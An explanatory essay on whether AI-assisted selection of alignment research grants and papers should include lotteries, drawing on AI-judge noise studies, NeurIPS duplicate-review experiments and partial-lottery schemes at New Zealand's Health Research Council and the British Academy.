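# Should AI-Assisted Selection of Alignment Research Include Randomization?

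## What is selected, who selects it, and what a lottery adds

AI-assisted selection of alignment research means using AI models to help decide which alignment proposals, papers and ideas receive money, computing power or a researcher's attention. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects, and how to keep such systems under human control. The field attracts many more proposals than funders can pay for, so funders reject most of them. Some research funders outside alignment now use a lottery for part of their selection. Whether AI-assisted selection should also include one is an open question.

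An evaluator is the person, panel or AI model that scores the work. Triage is a first sorting, in which an evaluator decides which candidates get a closer reading and which drop out. The simplest rule for turning scores into decisions is top-k selection, which ranks all the candidates and takes the best k. The funding line is the point in the ranking where the budget runs out. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) defines a partial lottery as a method that uses evaluations to set each candidate's chance of selection and then draws at random.

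### Where selection happens

Grant calls are the most visible case. In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project. The programme's web page, *The Alignment Project*, lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund received more than 800 applications, according to the institute's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed every application on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined full proposals, and 60 projects won grants. The first stage therefore eliminated all but 41 of the more than 740 unsuccessful applications, before the applicants had written full proposals. The announcement mentions no AI model, but a funder that wanted to save labour with one would probably use it at that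 first stage, and most of the model's mistakes would occur there too.

Fellowships choose on a smaller scale, one project per fellow or team. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge safety research, using 93 proposals from a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic as its starting material.

Journals allocate attention rather than money. MacKinlay and Riedel, in *An alignment journal coming soon*, describe peer review as a way to use researchers' scarce time to sort new ideas. Their project, the Alignment Journal, began with invited papers and planned to open to all authors in October 2026. Its editors decline some submissions without review, such as a benchmark paper that makes no conceptual advance.

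The newest kind of selection happens during the research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a team of AI agents that propose ideas and run their own experiments on an alignment problem. A person or a model then has to decide which ideas get computing time and which results a human reads. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect human researchers at a late stage of automation to resemble a funding body that assesses what its grants have produced.

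### Where an AI model can enter

The simplest arrangement is to give the model one proposal at a time and ask for a score. Scores are easy to rank, but some models grade more harshly than others. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models grade student essays and found that their average severity differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all of them tracked human grades about equally well. Severity does no harm to top-k selection by a single model, because it affects every proposal. It matters a great deal when a proposal must reach a fixed score, or when different models read different proposals. In the same study, moving to a newer version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points, so an update can change which proposals pass even if the pass mark stays the same.

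Alternatively, the model can compare two proposals at a time and pick the better one, which avoids the problem of scale. But 800 applications make 319,600 possible pairs, so in practice an evaluator would compare a sample of pairs and convert the wins and losses into ratings. Glicko-2, a rating method from chess, does this conversion. *APRES* (2026), which presents an AI system for revising papers, used it to rate manuscripts.

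A model can also filter submissions before people read them. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test of AI in a review process where generalist reviewers cut more than 70 letters of interest to about 15. Filters differ in how much they decide without a person. The Alignment Journal plans to start with a system that flags checkable errors for the editor. If the system proves accurate, the journal might later send flagged papers straight back to their authors, with an invitation to resubmit, before any editor sees them.

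Finally, a model can choose an AI agent's next experiment. The same model may both propose and evaluate ideas, and it may never write down the ones it passes over. Its operators would have to record the ideas it considered for anyone to review them later, as a grant funder can do with rejected applications.

### Why alignment work is hard to score

Some alignment tasks have a measurable outcome. Wen and colleagues gave their agents one such task, in which a held-out test scored every method the agents submitted, so nobody had to judge which method was better. They call such problems "outcome-gradable" and say that most of today's alignment research is not.

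Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone is not a major obstacle, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to write down the rule. Problems arise when a task is fuzzy and human judgement on it is also systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise.

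They think alignment has an unusual number of these, because researchers cannot put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead study proxies, such as honesty tests or small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and must judge how far the results apply to advanced AI. Bowkis and colleagues also list "steering a body of research", which is roughly what a research funder does: deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough.

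What counts as good work of this kind then depends largely on who is asked. Baig and colleagues had no outcome to check against, so they took the preferences of experienced safety researchers as the right answer. One of the Alignment Journal's criteria is that a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, and no test could settle whether a paper meets it. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, likewise see no single objective way to pick the best grant proposals in general. In their simulations, they compare a panel's ranking with the one the same panel would produce given unlimited time and knowledge.

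This limits what accuracy can mean for an AI evaluator. When the work can't be measured, a high score for the evaluator means that it agrees closely with a certain group of people. If those people share a blind spot, a model that matches them perfectly has it too. Later events are also less likely to correct a false rejection than a grant to a weak project, because the funded project at least produces something for others to criticise and the rejected one usually produces nothing. A false rejection here means turning down a proposal that closer reading or later results would have shown to be worth funding.

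### Five uses of chance

"Lottery" covers several procedures that have little in common beyond the random numbers.

- Breaking ties. Three proposals have the same grade, one place is left, and a draw settles it. Feliciani and colleagues list the Swiss National Science Foundation among the funders that do this.
- Drawing above a quality bar. Every proposal that meets a minimum standard enters the draw on equal terms, as at the Health Research Council of New Zealand.
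- Odds that rise with the score. With two places and four candidates, the chances might be 0, 20, 80 and 100 percent.
- Random checks of rejected work. A model drops 700 applications, and the funder sends 20 of them, picked blindly, to expert readers.
- Random assignment of evaluators or research directions. Some computer science conferences partly randomize which reviewer gets which paper, so that a dishonest author cannot count on a friendly one.

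Funders combine these approaches. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, for example, lets some of the panel's favourite proposals bypass the draw. Feliciani and colleagues also describe a full lottery, which uses no reviewers, but they know of no funder that has run one.

The graded odds in the list come from Goldberg and colleagues' example of their own rule, the Clipped Linear Lottery. A candidate with score *u* gets the chance *p* = *wu* + *b*, cut off at 0 and 1. The slope *w* sets how much the chance rises with the score, and the funder adjusts *b* so that the chances add up to the number of places. With *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.6, a score of 0.4 gives a chance of 20 percent and a score of 0.7 gives 80. The rule comes close to top-k selection when the slope is steep and to an equal draw among all candidates when it is flat.

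Graded odds are attractive because a small difference in score makes only a small difference in the chance of selection. Goldberg and colleagues show that under a common design with a hard threshold, one extra point from one reviewer can raise a candidate's chance from zero to one in three. The idea of graded odds predates their rule. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) suggested a lottery with several tiers, in which better-rated proposals get better odds, to spare applicants some of the effort that a pure competition wastes. But in 2024 Feliciani and colleagues knew of no funder that had used a weighted lottery.

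Random checks are somewhat different because they measure the evaluator's accuracy and need not change any awards. Suppose the expert readers find that 2 of the 20 rejected applications they check deserved a place on the shortlist. The best estimate is then that about 70 of the 700 did, although with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be under ten or over two hundred. Without the check, the funder would have no estimate of this number.

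### Planned chance and run-to-run noise

AI evaluators already have some unplanned randomness. A language model normally samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same model can give the same proposal different scores on separate runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the sampling varies.

The same model can give the same paper noticeably different scores. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had four open-weight models review 984 computational linguistics papers three times each with identical instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The three scores were not all the same for 40.5 percent of the papers, and they differed by more than half a point for 22.1 percent. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had models review ten papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ten times each. The scores had a standard deviation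 of about 0.5 rating points for several models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A threshold can magnify small differences between runs. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open scientific problems, identifies this as a threat to its own grading, because a submission has to pass every relevant item on a list and one item that comes out differently on a second run can flip the verdict. A funding cutoff works in much the same way. However, *APRES* found that committees of AI reviewers repeated their own decisions more consistently than human committees do, so noise is not unique to AI.

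An AI evaluator's run-to-run variation does not amount to a built-in lottery, and the simulation model that Feliciani and colleagues use helps to show why. They write a panel's evaluation of a proposal as the sum of what the panel would conclude under ideal conditions, a random error, and a bias that depends on some irrelevant feature of the proposal. Rerunning an AI model redraws part of the random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

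Suppose a model's average scores for two proposals differ by half a point, and its scores on single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise follows a bell curve, one run of each puts the proposal with the lower average ahead about one time in four. Averaging nine runs of each reduces that to below 2 percent. But if the model undervalues that proposal and it is actually the better one, averaging makes the model choose the wrong proposal more consistently. Sunkavalli found a similar effect with the essays, where repeated grading made a model's scores stable but not more accurate. Essays are very different from research proposals, but the statistical point applies to both.

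Noise also gives applicants odds that they cannot look up and that depend on the evaluator's temperature setting, the wording of its instructions and the model version. Anyone who can rerun the evaluator can keep doing so until they get the answer they want. In a planned lottery, the funder chooses the odds, can publish them, and draws only once. If the funder holds the lottery only among proposals above a quality bar, the evaluator's bias still affects which proposals enter, but not which of them win.

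### Chance compared with what

A lottery is usually compared with top-k selection by one AI model, which is a fairly weak baseline. A lottery that improves on it might still do worse than an ensemble, which combines the judgments of several different evaluators into a single evaluation, or than a few more days of expert reading.

The stage of selection also matters. At triage, the pool is large and nobody has read the candidates closely, whereas the experts on a final panel have. The stakes are lower still when choosing an AI agent's next experiment, since a poor choice may waste some hours of computing rather than a year's grant.

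Goldberg and colleagues collect the reasons that funders and their advisers give for using lotteries: to save panels from long arguments over tiny differences, to make decisions near the funding line less arbitrary, to encourage risky research, and to reduce the effect of reviewers' bias. The first reason mostly disappears when a model scores the proposals, because a model can rank the 60th and 61st without a meeting. Bias probably matters more. A human panel's biases affect one grant call, but if the funder, the journal and the research agents all rely on one model or near-copies of it (a monoculture), the same biases affect all of them, and a proposal rejected by one is likely to be rejected by the next for the same reason.

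A funder with a fixed number of places and a model's scores therefore has to ask whether filling some places by lottery, at triage or later, would yield better or broader alignment research than giving them to the work with the next-highest scores. It also has to compare the lottery with spending the same money on a second evaluator of a different kind. Random checks of rejected work are easier to justify because they take reading time but no places.

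## Duplicate panels and how often they disagree

Giving the same work to two groups of reviewers and comparing their decisions can show how much a decision depends on who reviews it. Funders rarely pay for this. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has done it twice, and researchers have done something close to it with grant applications.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the conference's two programme chairs picked about 10 percent of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate review committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes what happened to the 166 papers that completed the process. In 2021 new chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and this time nobody on either committee knew that a paper had a duplicate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin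 and colleagues, 2023) analyses 882 papers from that year.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

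Two committees that each reject three quarters of the papers will agree on many rejections even if they choose at random, so a disagreement rate of about a quarter is higher than it sounds. The last row is more informative. The other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, compared with 77 percent under random choice in 2021. By either measure, the 2021 committees were about a third of the way from random choice to perfect agreement.

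The 2014 figure of one half is based on only 40-odd accepted papers per committee, and Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the true figure could be below 40 percent or above 60. The 2021 result makes one half much more believable. The 2021 disagreement rate depends somewhat on how disagreement is counted. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those raises the rate to 27 percent. The rate falls to 16 percent if a split counts as agreement whenever either committee had marked its own decision as a close call, leaving aside papers that the accepting committee chose or considered for a talk.

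The committees disagreed most about the top papers. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks, and the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers, with three in common. If the conference had accepted only those papers, the other committee would have rejected 89 percent of one committee's choices, which is barely better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair because the organisers also consider how many people a talk would interest. But Beygelzimer and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved the acceptance threshold in other ways, and they warn that making the conference more selective would make it more arbitrary.

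### Grant panels

The best-known figures for grants come from a simulation in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011). It used the real scores of 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which had funded 620 of them. Each panel had seven to 13 members. For each proposal, the simulation repeatedly drew a new set of scores at random from those the panel's members had given, and checked whether the proposal finished above the funding line. Of the funded proposals, 59 percent sometimes fell below the line. Of all proposals, 9 percent finished above it in every draw, 29 percent in some, and 61 percent in none.

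A proposal counts as "sometimes funded" whether it lost in one draw out of many or in half of them, so the 59 percent figure doesn't show that most grants were decided by chance, though people often cite it that way. However, the members of a panel had all heard the same discussion, and Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their redrawn ones did.

They also describe an older experiment that did use new reviewers to reassess 75 proposals the US National Science Foundation had funded and 75 it had turned down. The decision changed for 25 percent of the proposals, compared with about half if it had been made by coin toss.

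A recent trial at the Volkswagen Foundation compared two procedures on the same 140 proposals. In one, the applicants reviewed each other's proposals. In the other, staff made a shortlist and a panel chose from it. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026) report in *Applicants as reviewers* that the applicants chose ten proposals and the panel 11, with three in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share fewer than one on average. Nine of the applicants' ten were also on the staff's shortlist, which contained half of all proposals. So the two procedures largely agreed on which proposals were worth a closer look, but much less on which should win.

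Other studies measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals rather than from who reviewed them. The largest, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, while the average of all a proposal's reviews, usually three to five, had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reports a much lower reliability, 0.2 for three reviewers, based on 412 scientists who read 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

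The most pessimistic result also concerns the NIH. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) conclude that an application's outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. But every application in that study eventually won funding, some after revision, and the same is true of Forscher and colleagues' sample. Reviewers who see only good and excellent proposals have little difference to detect, so reliability is low even if their scores are close together. At one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores differed least in absolute terms but had the lowest reliability, because the proposals scored so alike. The NIH studies are good evidence that reviewers can't rank strong proposals consistently, but little evidence on whether they can spot weak ones.

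### Why few places make it worse

To see how ordinary reviewer noise combines with a low acceptance rate, suppose 100 proposals are competing. Each proposal's value is the average score it would get if every qualified reviewer read it, and these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Only three reviewers read each proposal, and the average of their scores, the panel mean, differs from its value by a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The panel mean then has a reliability of 0.5, as at two of the Norwegian funders.

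With 10 places, a proposal needs a panel mean of about 1.81 to win one. The tenth-best proposal has a value of about 1.28. It deserves a place, but it gets one only if its three reviewers overrate it by 0.53 or more on average, which happens about 30 percent of the time. The table gives the chances for other proposals and other numbers of places.

| | 10 places | 25 places | 50 places |
|---|---|---|---|
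| Chance for a proposal better than 99% of the field | 70% | 92% | 99% |
| Better than 90% | 30% | 63% | 90% |
| Better than 80% | 17% | 46% | 80% |
| Better than 50% | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| Winners who would lose with three new reviewers | 68% | 52% | 33% |

The reviewers are equally good in all three columns. A strong proposal can survive a harsh reviewer when there are 50 places, but with 10 it needs some luck, because many slightly weaker proposals will take its place if their reviewers are kinder. The middle column is close to what NeurIPS found at a similar acceptance rate. The Alignment Project, which funded fewer than one in ten applications, was more selective than any of the three.

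Adding reviewers increases reliability, with diminishing returns. In this example, six reviewers would give a reliability of 0.67 and 12 would give 0.80. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. They consider that impractical for most funders.

### Error, standards and beliefs

The example treats all disagreement as random noise. Real reviewers disagree for at least three reasons: one of them has made a mistake, they apply different standards, or they believe different things about the world. Adding reviewers or discussion helps with some of these more than others.

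Mistakes are the easiest to fix. In some of the split NeurIPS decisions, one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work and the other had not. An extra reviewer makes it more likely that someone notices, and the others can check a broken proof once someone points it out. But mistakes may explain only a small share of the disagreements. When the 2021 chairs showed the people in charge of split papers the other committee's reviews, they said in only 7 percent of responses that the other committee had been right. They called the paper a borderline case in 48 percent and stood by their own decision in 45 percent. People do not like to admit mistakes, so the 7 percent is probably too low.

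Reviewers apply different standards even when they notice the same things. Pier and colleagues' 2018 study found that reviewers did not agree on how a given number of strengths and weaknesses should translate into a score. One of the researchers said that individual reviewers were nevertheless "internally consistent" (quoted in Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*).

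Differences in reviewers' general strictness, which a funder could correct for with arithmetic, explain only a small part of this disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence split the variation in the 2014 scores into a part that reviewers of a paper shared (1.28), a part due to each reviewer's general strictness (0.24) and a part due to a particular reviewer's opinion of a particular paper (1.27). In the Norwegian data, removing every reviewer's general strictness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. The rest arises because some reviewers care more about originality and others about rigour, and they weigh these differently from one proposal to the next. Adding reviewers makes the panel mean more stable by bringing it closer to the average standard of the reviewer pool, but that standard may not be the right one.

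Reviewers who agree on what would make a project valuable may still hold different beliefs about whether its method will work. In alignment, they may disagree about whether an experiment on a small model provides any evidence about a much more capable one. Adding reviewers gives a better estimate of what researchers in the field believe, but those researchers may be wrong. Discussion can help if one reviewer knows of evidence that the others lack. Otherwise only the research can settle the disagreement, and it may never happen if the panel rejects the proposal.

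None of these studies measures how much disagreement comes from beliefs and how much from standards. There is one hint. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their expertise to agree more than general panel members, and found about 15 percent more disagreement among them. Experts may know more of the open questions in their field, although funders may also have sent them the hardest proposals. If expertise does make people disagree more, replacing generalists with specialists will not make alignment grants any less dependent on who reviews them. (*TASTE* relies on exactly such specialists.)

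### What discussion does

Panels meet partly to resolve these differences. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested whether they succeed. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, they set up four NIH-style panels, with 42 experienced reviewers and a common pool of 25 cancer research applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance.

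After discussion, average agreement rose from 0.09 to 0.67 within panels but fell from 0.23 to −0.05 between them. For example, one application, under the pseudonym Abel, received average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 from its reviewers in three of the panels before the meetings, where lower is better. After discussion, the first two averages were unchanged and the third had worsened to 5.0.

Recordings of the meetings suggest this happened because each panel worked out for itself what the scores meant, and nothing made the panels arrive at the same meaning. Reviewers often challenged each other's scores, as in the remark that gave the paper its title. In one case, three reviewers had settled on a 4, but all changed to a 5 after the chair commented that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems.

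The fall in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them. Only 12 applications were discussed by two or more panels, and a separate test of whether the panels' scores had moved apart was borderline significant. The safer conclusion is that discussion did not bring the panels closer. An earlier Finnish experiment, in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals, supports this. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores.

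A panel's unanimity is weak evidence that its decision is right. For 24 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. A funder with money for more reviewing would probably gain more from extra independent scores than from longer meetings.

### "Selection is already a lottery"

Many people conclude from this evidence that selection already depends on luck, so funders should admit it and hold a lottery. Kent (2016), writing about an analysis of NIH scores, described one stage of the process as "pretty much a random lottery". In *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, Valdivia (2021) argues at length that experts disagree so often that an applicant needs to be lucky enough to get sympathetic reviewers, and that no reform will remove that luck. Valdivia therefore proposes that agencies make it official by holding a draw among proposals that reviewers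 have already screened for quality.

The premise that panel scores are noisy is largely true, but noise alone does not justify a lottery, because noisy scores still carry information about quality. A noisy panel already works like a lottery with weighted odds. In the example with 10 places for 100 proposals, an excellent proposal has a 70 percent chance of selection and a middling one has 3 percent, while an equal draw would give each 10 percent. The ten winners chosen by panel mean have an average value of about 1.24, compared with 1.75 under perfect knowledge and 0 under an equal draw. At NeurIPS, the second committee accepted half of the papers that the first had accepted, while a random paper had less than a one in four chance of acceptance.

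Reviewers can agree for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both scored papers by counting their references. Forscher and colleagues found that NIH reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, possibly because publications are easy to count. Only later results can show whether shared opinion tracks merit. Wang offers some evidence that it does, since rejected conference papers with higher mean panel scores later collected more citations than a random draw of rejected papers would have.

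Valdivia's proposal keeps the screening, and Graves and colleagues suggest a narrower draw, only among proposals that a panel finds hard to separate. The example suggests that this would lower the value of the funded work only slightly. If the top five proposals win outright and the next ten draw lots for the other five places, the winners' average value falls from 1.24 to about 1.19. If reviewers' errors are purely random, a draw near the funding line cannot improve the average quality of what gets funded, so it needs another justification. Besides the usual reasons of cost and bias, Valdivia argues that applicants may risk bolder ideas if a cautious proposal no longer improves their odds once it has passed the screening.

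Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if reviewers will make errors anyway, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that the same kind of paper does not lose every time. Authors already benefit from this variety. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, at least 427 later appeared in other journals or conferences, where different people had judged them. If funders and journals all replaced their human panels with the same AI model, that variety would disappear. Two copies of the model would rarely disagree in a NeurIPS-style experiment, and selection would no longer be "already a lottery" in the sense that Valdivia means. A funder that wanted to keep some of the variety would have to restore it deliberately, by using different evaluators or a draw.

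## New Zealand and the British Academy: a draw among all proposals above a quality bar

The simplest partial lottery gives every proposal above a quality bar an equal chance of funding. New Zealand's main government funder of health research, the Health Research Council, has run one since 2013. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, adopted the same design in 2022 for grants that are smaller and much more numerous.

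### Explorer Grants

The council's Explorer Grants fund early ideas that might transform a field but lack the supporting data required for its ordinary grants. Each grant is worth up to NZ$150,000 over at most two years. The scheme accounts for 2 percent of the council's annual spending, according to Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. The council thought a draw suited this work because risky proposals with unpredictable outcomes are hard to compare and may even be inappropriate to score.

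Applicants submit six pages without their names. Under the original rules, three assessors each voted yes or no on whether the idea was potentially transformative and whether it was viable. An obvious next step in existing research did not count as transformative. Proposals with at least two yes votes entered a pool. Staff then gave each one a random number in Excel and funded them in ascending order until the money ran out.

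The council still uses the draw, with some changes. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) add a third criterion, that the research is likely to advance Māori health. They also end the committee meetings that discussed some of the proposals on which assessors disagreed, so the separate votes now decide those cases. The council's governing body gives final approval and can take government priorities into account, so the draw may not fully determine which proposals are funded. Researchers at the University of Auckland won seven grants in the 2026 round, according to the university's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026).

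For most applicants, the assessors mattered more than the draw. From 2013 to 2019 they rejected 308 of 394 applications, the draw eliminated another 30, and 56 won grants. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money for every proposal that passed. Only the first round looked much like a lottery, when three of the 17 proposals in the pool won grants. Over the seven years, a proposal above the bar had a 65 percent chance of a grant.

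Whether a proposal clears the bar also depends partly on luck. If 60 percent of all qualified assessors would pass a proposal, a majority of three assessors chosen at random will still reject it about 35 percent of the time. The draw does not reduce this source of luck.

### What applicants thought

The council contacted 325 applicants for a survey, and 126 replied. Liu and colleagues found that 63 percent of respondents considered a random process acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 percent did not. For other types of grant, 40 percent supported using one and 37 percent opposed it.

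Winners were more likely to approve of the draw, and also more likely to answer the survey. Among respondents from the 2013 to 2018 rounds, 78 percent of winners accepted the draw for Explorer Grants, compared with 44 percent of those the assessors had rejected. Only five respondents had reached the pool and lost the draw. Three of them accepted its use for Explorer Grants, but none wanted it for other grants.

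The 2019 applicants are more informative because they answered before they knew their results, and 68 percent of them replied. Subtracting the earlier respondents from the totals shows that 37 of the 50 who replied, or 74 percent, accepted the draw, so the approval doesn't come only from grateful winners. However, the scheme advertised its lottery, so researchers who dislike lotteries may not have applied.

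Much of the support was conditional. Several respondents accepted a draw if the proposals in it were of equal merit, and ten suggested funding the outstanding ones directly and drawing among the rest. A small trial at the University of Leeds, which randomized six applications from the upper middle of the field and funded one, met similar doubts. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) reports that participants saw modest gains in efficiency and in reducing bias, but worried about fairness and quality.

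### The British Academy's trial

The British Academy's Small Research Grants pay up to £10,000 towards the direct costs of a project lasting up to two years. Assessors used to rank the proposals. Under the new system, described in the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*, they check the quality and interest of the proposal, the applicant's ability to carry it out, the method, the timescale and the costs. Every proposal that passes enters the draw on equal terms.

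The British Academy's assessors judge an applicant's ability by track record, whereas New Zealand's assessors do not see names. A well-known scholar may therefore find it easier to pass the British Academy's bar.

The Academy now tells unsuccessful applicants either which criteria they failed or that they were unlucky in the draw. An applicant who loses the draw may resubmit the proposal once unchanged, though the Academy does not promise that it will pass the bar again. The Academy could therefore test its assessors' consistency with little effort by counting how many unchanged proposals pass a second time, but its announcements of results don't include this count.

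The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round before the change to over 1,100 in the latest round. Around 60 percent passed the bar in each round. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025* (2026) lists 456 Small Research Grants for 2025–26. If the year's two rounds each attracted about 1,100 applications and 60 percent passed, a proposal had roughly a one in five chance of winning when submitted, and one in three once it passed the bar.

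### Who applies and who wins

The Academy publishes the ethnic background of applicants and winners before and after the change. Its chief executive, Hetan Shah, gave broader figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The last column of the table shows each group's share of awards divided by its share of applications, so a value of 1 means the group won at the same rate as applicants overall.

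| Group | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after | Relative success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% | 0.85 → 0.89 |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% | 0.67 → 0.75 |
| All non-white applicants (Shah's figures) | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% | 0.76 → 0.97 |

Most of the change in Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards comes from who applied. If their relative success had stayed at 0.85, they would have won about 16 percent of awards after the draw was introduced, and they actually won 17 percent. The percentages for Black researchers are too small and too heavily rounded to show whether their success rate changed.

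In Shah's figures, by contrast, a better success rate accounts for nearly half of the rise in non-white applicants' share of awards to 34 percent. At their old relative success of 0.76, they would have won about 27 percent. The two sets of figures may differ because they cover different groups and perhaps different rounds. In both, the rise in applications accounts for at least half of the increase in awards. Shah said he had not anticipated this "signalling effect", in which the lottery encouraged applications from people who would previously have ruled themselves out.

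A before-and-after comparison can't show that the lottery caused the change. More researchers might have applied anyway, for example because their universities had less money. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the change in Small Research Grant applicants with the change over the same period in two of the Academy's fellowship schemes, which had no lottery. This partly solves the problem, because it removes the effect of anything that influenced all three schemes equally.

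After the switch, about 500 more people applied each year, with a disproportionately large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Applicant numbers rose both inside and outside the Russell Group, an association of large research universities. This is the best evidence that the new system changed who applies, but fellowships attract people at particular career stages, so they may not indicate what small-grant applicants would have done without the switch. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the draw from that of everything else that came with it, such as the new feedback and the publicity.

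The mix of institutions winning awards changed little. Researchers who were independent or based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London won 87 percent of awards, up from 85 percent. The Academy also reports awards to institutions it had rarely or never supported before, including Abertay University and the Alan Turing Institute, though some new recipients are to be expected when applications nearly double.

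### The reasons for a draw

The Academy adopted the draw partly to save assessors' time. Ken Emond, its head of research awards, said that assessors had spent a significant amount of time on "very fine distinctions" near the end of the process, according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*. A draw removes that stage, but if a round grows from 600 applications to 1,100, assessors must spend 45 percent less time on each one to keep the total the same. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says that the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers, but the Academy has published no figures for their hours. Liu and colleagues did not ask New Zealand's assessors about their hours.

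The Academy also hoped to save applicants time, since a proposal only has to be good enough to pass. In New Zealand, 75 percent of respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application, and 16 percent said they had spent less time. Their median estimate was ten days. Liu and colleagues think the likely explanation is that applicants still had to persuade the assessors.

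A draw removes bias only among proposals above the bar, and a single round can still be uneven by chance. If a group makes up 19 percent of a pool of 660 proposals and 230 win, its share of the winners will usually fall between 15 and 23 percent. When the Natural Environment Research Council, another UK funder, evaluated its own partly randomized scheme, it found some evidence of less bias than under earlier schemes, but the difference was small and depended heavily on which proposals happened to be drawn (NERC, 2025).

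The evidence is weakest on whether a draw leads to more unconventional research. Shah said the Academy now funds more ideas that "go against the stream", but gave no measure of this. In New Zealand, 69 percent of respondents said the lottery had not affected how they approached or wrote their application. Explorer Grants may well attract unusual ideas, but that could be because assessors reject any proposal they don't consider transformative, a test a funder could apply without a draw.

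### Whether the research is any better

A larger and more varied group of applicants may be valuable in itself, but it does not show that the funded research is better. Neither funder appears to have published a comparison of the research its draws selected with what a ranking would have selected. The Academy's annual report gives an average of 2.5 publications per award but no comparable figure for ranked awards.

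The Volkswagen Foundation has come closest, with Experiment!, a scheme for risky ideas. From 2017, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation then entered all the eligible proposals, including the jury's choices, into a lottery and drew the same number again. The programme's manager, Ulrike Bischler, says in Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60 percent of projects in both groups led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that the foundation also found similar results for patents, later funding and careers.

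This is some evidence that the jury's favourites were no better than the other eligible proposals, but it is a weak test. Experiment! made only 183 grants, some before the draws began. Even if all 183 had been in the comparison and split evenly between the two groups, equal results would be compatible with a real difference of up to 14 percentage points in either direction. Whether a project published anything is also a poor measure for a scheme intended to produce a few exceptional successes.

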